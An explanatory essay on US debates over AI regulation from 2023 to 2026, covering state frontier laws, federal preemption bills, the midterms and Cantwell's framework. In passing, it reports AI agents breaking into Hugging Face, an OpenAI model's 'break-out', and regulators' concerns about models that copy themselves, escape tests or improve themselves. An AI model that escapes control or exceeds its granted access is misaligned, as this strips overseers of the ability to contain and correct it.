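Both cases for a federal AI regulator came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Its safety standards would include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, wanted a cabinet-level body and a safety review before wide release. He relied more on harms that had already happened, such as a chatbot's false claim that a law professor had sexually harassed someone. "An FDA for Algorithms" (2016), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, had already proposed a federal agency that could require approval before companies sold the most dangerous algorithms.

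Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, told the senators to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up serving the companies they oversee, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue.

Hawley nevertheless joined the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, in publishing a framework that September that proposed an independent licensing body. It would have licensed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which mattered most to people worried about catastrophe, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework also included a right to sue AI companies and protections for children, but it was only a short outline, and Congress never turned it into law. In autumn 2025, the two senators returned to the subject but split it into separate bills. One would have the Department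 of Energy test frontier models, and another, the GUARD Act, would keep AI companions away from minors.

### California's two attempts

California came closer to creating a regulator. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The first version would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Amendments in August removed the division but kept a nine-member board, which would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model and to the rules for auditors.

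Some opponents used present harms as an argument against the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained to Wiener that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. In his September veto message, Governor Newsom made a related objection, that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting or with sensitive data. The same month he signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, which deals with labelling AI-generated content.

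It's hard to know how much these arguments mattered. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, though Anthropic had said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A governor who gives in to his state's largest companies will usually give some other reason. But the objection about present harms let Democrats oppose a safety bill without appearing to side with the industry.

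Supporters of the long-term-risk case got a law passed by giving up the regulator. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had no board, no requirement to be able to shut a model down and no general duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

Bills on present harms fared much the same that autumn. Newsom signed SB 243 on companion chatbots but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from children. He also vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill to limit employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. He was therefore accepting the milder bill on both present harms and catastrophe more than choosing between the two concerns. New York did something similar in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

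### How child safety saved the frontier laws

Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' rights, then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this result with the narrower proposals of 2026.

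Concern for children's safety did more to defeat the ban than fear of catastrophe did. But the vote also protected SB 53, which the California legislature had not yet passed, and the RAISE Act, which was waiting for Hochul's signature. Concern about chatbots and deepfakes therefore helped people who worried mainly about superintelligence get their first American laws.

Supporters of an override responded by exempting laws that protect children. After they failed to attach a new version to the annual defence bill, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December in which he told White House officials to recommend legislation overriding conflicting state laws. The resulting framework, released in March 2026, would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and control where companies build data centres, according to Biometric Update's *Senate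 Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

The framework also advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. This would have left frontier development with almost no binding rules, since the states would have lost their authority over it and no federal agency would have gained any. By June, after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, administration officials were themselves discussing mandatory approval of models.

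### The bargain over preemption

In the House bills of 2026, supporters of a federal system had to accept preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Bullock describes how Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Under their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, Trahan would have got new federal oversight of frontier developers, and Obernolte would have got a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies offered and used AI.

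Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish between federalizing these laws and overriding them. The draft would also have overridden AB 2013 and part of SB 942, two of the laws Newsom signed in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

It is harder to say what else counts as regulating development. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with children. A company might comply by adding a filter to its app, which is part of offering the product, or by retraining the model, which is development. If only retraining worked, the company could argue that the state was in effect regulating development. Bullock expects courts to be receptive to that argument. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban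 effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law had put beyond the state's control.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. It might also have overridden parts of the many state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's. Bullock, who mainly works on catastrophic risk, thought the draft's federal system was the best anyone had proposed, but he still opposed passing it as written. He thought a reasonable compromise would have been to override only the state laws that the federal rules directly replaced. He thought this would have won over most safety groups and made some child-safety advocates neutral or supportive.

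The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, moved in that direction, and Anthropic's October draft took a similar approach. According to Hashim, both would override state laws on frontier AI but explicitly preserve those on child safety and some other subjects.

| Proposal | State laws on catastrophic risk | State laws on child safety and consumers |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill (May 2025) | Blocked for ten years | Mostly blocked, except general laws |
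| White House framework (March 2026) | Overridden | General laws spared |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Overridden for three years | Spared, unless they regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Overridden | Child-safety laws explicitly spared |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child-safety laws explicitly spared |
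| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Stronger laws survive | Not the target |

The sponsors defend the override as a way to avoid differing state rules. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states first work out common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally.

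The patchwork argument is weakest for the laws these bills would override. Only three states have frontier laws, and those laws share most of their definitions and duties. The hundreds of other state AI laws vary more, but the 2026 bills mostly leave them alone. Politics explains this choice better than compliance costs do. After the 99–1 vote, overriding a law that protects children looked nearly impossible, but few voters could name SB 53, California's frontier law.

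If Congress overrode state AI laws, the larger loss for safety groups would be the laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock calls the existing laws a foundation, and expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress overrode them and then failed to update its own law, the country could be left with rules written for the models of 2026. Anthropic's draft increased this risk because it never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

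Anthropic's draft is also hard to reconcile with the company's published policy. Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only if it created a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposals, and then only for specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. The draft met the second condition fairly well, since it left most other state laws in place, but it is hard to see how it met the first when evaluators could certify themselves.

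Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act lets stronger state laws survive, probably because overriding them had lost its value to Democrats. The override was a concession to Obernolte when Republicans controlled Congress, and it had brought Trahan months of criticism from her own side. The House Democrats' AI commission said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and ARI ran advertisements in her home state against a ban on state AI laws. Then agents broke into Hugging Face, which made stronger state laws more likely, and Democrats won the midterm elections.

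Overriding state laws is still part of the debate, however. According to Stan, the Senate draft that negotiators were discussing in September would also have overridden them. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, still wants any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

### Who is on which side

Safety groups and groups concerned with children, consumers and workers agree most readily when defending states' power to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the June draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that state laws did far more for children and consumers. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the override of state laws a "generational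 mistake". His group wants states to keep "full authority to legislate" until a strong federal system is in place.

This alliance is weaker when it has to propose something. Child-safety groups have little reason to fight a bill that overrides only frontier AI laws, because child-safety laws would survive. AI safety groups could then be left to oppose the bill alone. They may also accept a trade that other groups would reject, since someone who fears a catastrophe in 2028 might give up several state laws in exchange for a federal power to halt a model.

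The companies' positions have changed considerably since 2023. Altman proposed licensing that year, but in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI and Anthropic now both support some federal oversight, and both would limit the government's power to block a model. They have commercial reasons to prefer one national rule. Anthropic also has reason to fear giving officials discretion, because the June order in effect made it withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely. Hashim thinks this experience shaped Anthropic's draft.

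Free-market groups agree with the companies on a national standard but not on how much it should contain. Cato opposes a licensing agency, while Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep states from regulating the national market. Their arguments are closer to the White House's March framework than to anything Congress has considered since.

Both parties are divided. Among Republicans, Cruz and Obernolte want to limit the states, while Hawley wants mandatory federal testing. Blackburn has proposed her own national framework, with what The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* describes as strict safeguards for children. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the July bill and cited OpenAI's break-out that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Democrats disagree mainly over how much to concede. Suhas Subramanyam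 of Virginia backed the July bill as an imperfect measure that Congress could pass and the president might sign, while the party's progressives wanted much more.

### Election money and polls

The industry tried to make candidates afraid of regulating it. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

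Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the AI industry's political spending achieved little. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton, reports that pro-AI funds and Elon Musk gained almost nothing. It puts the spending at nearly half a billion dollars, but this figure may cover Musk alone, and much of his spending was unrelated to AI regulation. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the pro-AI fund Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while funds that support AI safety won widely.

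One competitive race is weak evidence of whether the money works, particularly in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. The result also doesn't show that voters chose a frontier regulator. Hashim, who welcomes stronger legislation, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result may still have a practical effect, because members of Congress who conclude from it that the industry's money is ineffective will be less afraid of that money.

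Polls show broad support for regulation, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and polling on SB 1047 is an unusually clear example. In a 2024 poll for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars and might drive companies out of the state. Only 28% supported the bill as described, and 46% opposed it. Neither question was neutral, because the first mentioned no drawbacks and the second described little besides drawbacks.

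A poll question is more useful when it makes people choose between two things they might want. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 80% said it should. But the question combined two subjects, so someone worried only about stolen personal data would have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons.

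The most recent evidence is a Reuters poll from October 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says most voters want new regulations and think Trump's administration and Congress don't take AI's risks seriously enough. New regulations could mean an age limit for chatbots, cheaper electricity for a data centre's neighbours or a licensing agency, so the poll doesn't show which of the two cases the public prefers, or whether it wants a new regulator.

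### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to bring the two cases together in October 2026. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles that cover both "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Five concern standards, testing, disclosure, partnerships with industry and international cooperation. The sixth combines protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions made with AI.

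NIST would write measurable safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover hacking, weapons, loss of control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape from tests. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously. A company should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards. Companies would also have to report incidents, including unsafe self-improvement.

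The framework is much stronger than the bill on voluntary testing standards that Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year with the Republican senator Todd Young. But it is an outline without legislative text, and it leaves open the main question about a regulator, which is who would stop a release if a model failed its audit. NIST has never had that kind of enforcement role. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be worked out in later negotiations, perhaps with civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

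The two cases also get unequal treatment. The audit before release would check a model against standards for catastrophic harm, so a chatbot that encouraged suicidal users could still pass. One way to join the cases more closely would be to add tests of long conversations with distressed users to the same audit. This would protect families before a product reached them, but it would also slow the audit and require expertise in psychology that NIST would have to hire or borrow.

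The aide said the framework could become more than one bill. Splitting it would make it easier to pass, because senators who agree about children but not about superintelligence could vote for one part. It would also let Congress pass the popular part and drop the other, or attach an override of state frontier AI laws to the bill on catastrophic risk without upsetting child-safety groups. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework split in much the same way.

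### The new Congress

Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee from January 2027. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 for neglecting present harms, is seeking to lead the House Science Committee. In those posts, both would have considerable influence over any regulator based at NIST or CAISI. Lofgren says Democrats will write "responsible regulations" while encouraging innovation. Trahan plans bills on independent testing and on companies' liability for what their AI systems do. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers.

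Frontier AI will have to compete for lawmakers' time with other matters, including other AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, has named the effect of data centres on electricity bills as one of his priorities. Almost any voter can understand this present harm, and drafting a law on it doesn't require expertise in AI.

The largest obstacle is the president, who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with the best results Hashim mentions, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives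 to override one.

Hashim nevertheless expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. He thinks the election defeat may lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign a bill he would once have rejected. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, instead thinks the same election creates an opening for light regulation, because a bill has to survive a veto.

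The veto probably favours Londoño's outcome if nothing else changes, because Trump can refuse a strong bill and wait. He could also demand a broad override of state laws in exchange for his signature, which would put the safety groups back where they were in June. But his administration has already forced one model off the market and told developers to hire auditors, so his opposition to mandatory rules is less firm than his statements suggest. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He said Democrats could get around the president's opposition by putting AI rules into a bill that has to pass every year, or a crisis could create enough support to overcome a veto.

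Congressional committees don't need the president's signature to investigate. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security and any AI systems that had acted in ways their designers did not intend. As members of the minority, they could not compel full answers. From January they will be able to issue subpoenas, and Greg Casar already wants AI executives to testify under oath.
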